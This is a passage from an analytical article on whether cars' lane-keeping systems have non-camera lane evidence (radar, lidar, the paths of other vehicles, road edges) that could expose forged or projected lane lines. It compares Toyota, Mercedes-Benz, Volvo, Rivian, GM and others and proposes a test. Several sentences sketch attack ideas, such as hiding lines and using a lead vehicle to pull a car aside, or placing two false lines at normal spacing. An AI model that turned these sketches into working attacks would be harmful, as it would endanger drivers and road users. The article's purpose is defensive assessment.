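Mercedes-Benz cars may come closer to having lane evidence that doesn't come from a camera. If their software averages the lane lines with the path of a vehicle ahead, that path would counteract a forged line to a degree that depends on the weights, which the company doesn't disclose.

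Toyota warns drivers that the car may follow another vehicle that changes lanes, sways or leaves its lane. Even a vehicle that drives very close to one line can draw the car out of its lane. An attacker could hide the lines and then use a second vehicle to lead the car aside, though this would take good timing and the driver might notice.

### Road edges and lane width

Some production cars detect the edge of the road as well as the lane lines, but the documented examples use cameras. According to the older RAV4 manual, the front camera detects a "course", which is the boundary between the asphalt and grass, soil or a curb. Tesla's cameras also detect road edges.

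This evidence still gives the car something to compare with a false line, as the curb did in the sunlight experiments, but mud or glare across the whole image can affect both. Radar could supply similar evidence in bad light, but none of these nine makers documents using it this way.

Toyota's newer system also operates only in lanes about 3 to 4 meters wide, which could stop some forgeries. In a 3.6-meter lane, a false line that replaced one real line would make the lane too wide if it lay more than 0.4 meters outside the real line, or too narrow if it lay more than 0.6 meters inside. The 1.0-meter shifts in the earlier examples would exceed these limits if they affected only one line. The lane in the canopy experiment was 1.6 meters wide, so Toyota's function should not have operated there.

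The width condition gives no protection if both lines move together. A dirty road patch that bends the whole lane, or two false lines at a normal spacing, can leave the width unchanged. Toyota gives only approximate limits and doesn't say how long the width must be outside them before the function stops, so a short forgery might still have some effect. Because the measurement comes from the same camera, a plausible width doesn't confirm that the detected lane is real.

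### Volvo gives up its lidar

Volvo made lidar standard on the EX90 and ES90, then removed it in stages. *No more LiDAR sensors for Volvo EX90, ES90, and Polestar 3* (AutoBuzz.my, 2025) reported that it became optional in late October 2025 and that the Polestar 3 would lose its lidar from 2026. Luminar, the lidar supplier, objected to the change. Volvo ended their contract on November 14, and Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection on December 15. In late July 2026, Volvo confirmed that it had abandoned its plans for lidar functions in the EX90 and ES90.

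Volvo Cars' *EX90 and ES90 vehicles without lidar* cites customer demand and a limited supply of the hardware. Electrek adds supply chain risk and Luminar's alleged failure to meet its contract. Volvo also told The Drive that it was ending its relationship with Luminar. None of these reasons is a finding that lidar failed to detect lanes, so Volvo's decision to drop it provides little evidence about whether lidar would work as a lane check.

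Volvo is compensating owners who bought cars with lidar, and those in Norway will get 18,000 kroner (about $1,900) each. AutoTechInsight's *Volvo pays US$1,900 to Norwegian EX90, ES90 owners over lidar drop* reports that Volvo will also phase out data collection in cars already delivered. A later software update is therefore unlikely to let these cars check lanes with lidar.

Elon Musk took the news as support for Tesla's reliance on cameras. Electrek objected that the EX90 is far from camera-only, since it still has five radars and 16 ultrasonic sensors besides its eight exterior cameras. That objection is fair for obstacles but matters less for lanes, because the radars could help expose a false line only if Volvo used them to detect road edges or to track other vehicles as lane evidence.

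### Rivian plans to add one

Rivian, by contrast, is adding lidar, but later than it first suggested. In December 2025, it announced that its R2 sport utility vehicle would get lidar and a new computer in late 2026. The R2 went on sale in June 2026 without them. Lambert (2026), in *Rivian*, reports that employees will get the first cars with lidar before the end of 2026 and that customers will have to wait until 2027.

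*Rivian LiDAR and RAP1* (Castillo, 2026) reports that, according to Rivian's support page, neither delaying delivery nor paying for Autonomy+, the company's more advanced driver assistance, guarantees a car with lidar. In December 2026, then, an R2 on sale to the public has no lidar, and Rivian has not set a month for the first customer deliveries.

Lambert also reports that Rivian says its lidar now costs "a few hundred dollars" per car, compared with thousands or even tens of thousands several years ago. Volvo's payment to each Norwegian owner is several times Rivian's current figure. In 2021, Sato and colleagues objected that a suitable unit cost at least $4,000. Their figure and Rivian's may not cover the same kind of sensor or the same parts, but cost is a weaker objection than it was.

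Rivian has announced the lidar hardware for the R2 but has not disclosed whether the car's lane estimate will use it. The software could use the lidar only to find obstacles, or it could feed the lidar data into a network that also depends on the cameras. A separate lidar lane estimate would provide a much clearer check. Even after the lidar arrives, we won't know whether the R2 has independent lane evidence until Rivian describes the software.

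GM once described such a use more explicitly. Its planned Ultra Cruise system would have used a lidar behind the windshield to help detect lane markings as well as vehicles, according to Automotive Fleet. In August 2026, GM instead described plans for a version of Super Cruise that would let drivers look away from the road, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028. GM said it was testing hundreds of prototypes with the necessary sensors, but didn't list them in that account.

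### The documented position in late 2026

The table separates sensors that detect obstacles or other vehicles from evidence that makers say informs the lane estimate. A dash marks a point that is still unchecked.

| System | Sensors besides cameras | Documented use for obstacles or traffic | Documented lane evidence | Stored lane map | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model Y | No lidar or radar | Cameras | Cameras | — | Tesla, undated; Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, 2025 |
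| Honda lane keeping | — | — | Camera detects lines | — | Honda, undated |
| Ford BlueCruise | Radar | Radar and cameras | Lane lines; role of each sensor not disclosed | Mapped highways; lane detail not disclosed | Ford, February 2026 |
| GM Super Cruise | Radar | Radar detects other vehicles | Camera detects lines | Yes | GM, August 2026; GM TechLink, undated |
| Toyota, Safety Sense 3.0 | Radar | Camera and radar detect vehicles | Lane lines; paths of other vehicles if lines are unclear | — | Toyota, undated |
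| Kia Lane Following Assist | — | — | Lane lines; vehicle ahead if lines are lost, up to 45 mph | — | Kia, 2027 manual |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Steering Assist | Radar | Radar supports cruise control | Lane markings and vehicles ahead, depending on speed | — | Mercedes-Benz, November 2021 |
| Volvo EX90 and ES90 | Radar and ultrasonic; lidar on earlier cars | Lidar functions never arrived | None from lidar | — | Electrek, July 2026 |
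| Rivian R2 | Lidar planned for customers in 2027 | Not disclosed for lidar | Not disclosed for lidar | — | Lambert, September 2026 |

Toyota's non-camera lane evidence is the best documented, because Toyota lists radar among the sensors that detect the vehicles its cars can follow. But the camera also detects those vehicles, and Toyota doesn't say whether the radar could track them alone if the camera were blinded.

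Mercedes-Benz's documents are about five years old and describe the generation sold then, so newer cars may work differently. Ford's and GM's descriptions are recent, but a software update can change how a car uses its existing sensors.

### Rules and tests

The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and found that overreliance on automation contributed to them. In March 2026, it called for stronger US guidelines and performance standards for the safety features of partial automation, better driver monitoring, and requirements to record crash data.

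None of these recommendations is specifically for a second source of lane evidence. Better monitoring could still help, because an attentive driver is the last safeguard when a car mistakes a false line for a real one. Crash data could also help investigators if it included the lane the car had detected. A projected line leaves no trace on the road, so without that record a crash might look like an ordinary steering error.

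The carmakers' documents don't show whether regulators elsewhere require more. The relevant rules include UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, Regulation 171 on driver control assistance, and China's driver-assistance standard. Euro NCAP, a European consumer program, also tests lane support. We have not checked whether any of these requires a second lane source or tests false markings, so we can't conclude that they all ignore the problem.

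A car with a good camera can pass a test on clean, genuine lines without any other source of lane evidence, so that test can't show whether it has one. A tester could project a false line onto a closed road while leaving the real lines visible, then repeat the run behind a vehicle that stays in its lane. If the car followed the false line when alone but kept to its lane behind the other vehicle, that vehicle's path probably influenced the steering. The tester would need to repeat both runs several times and make sure the vehicle ahead didn't block the camera's view of the false line.
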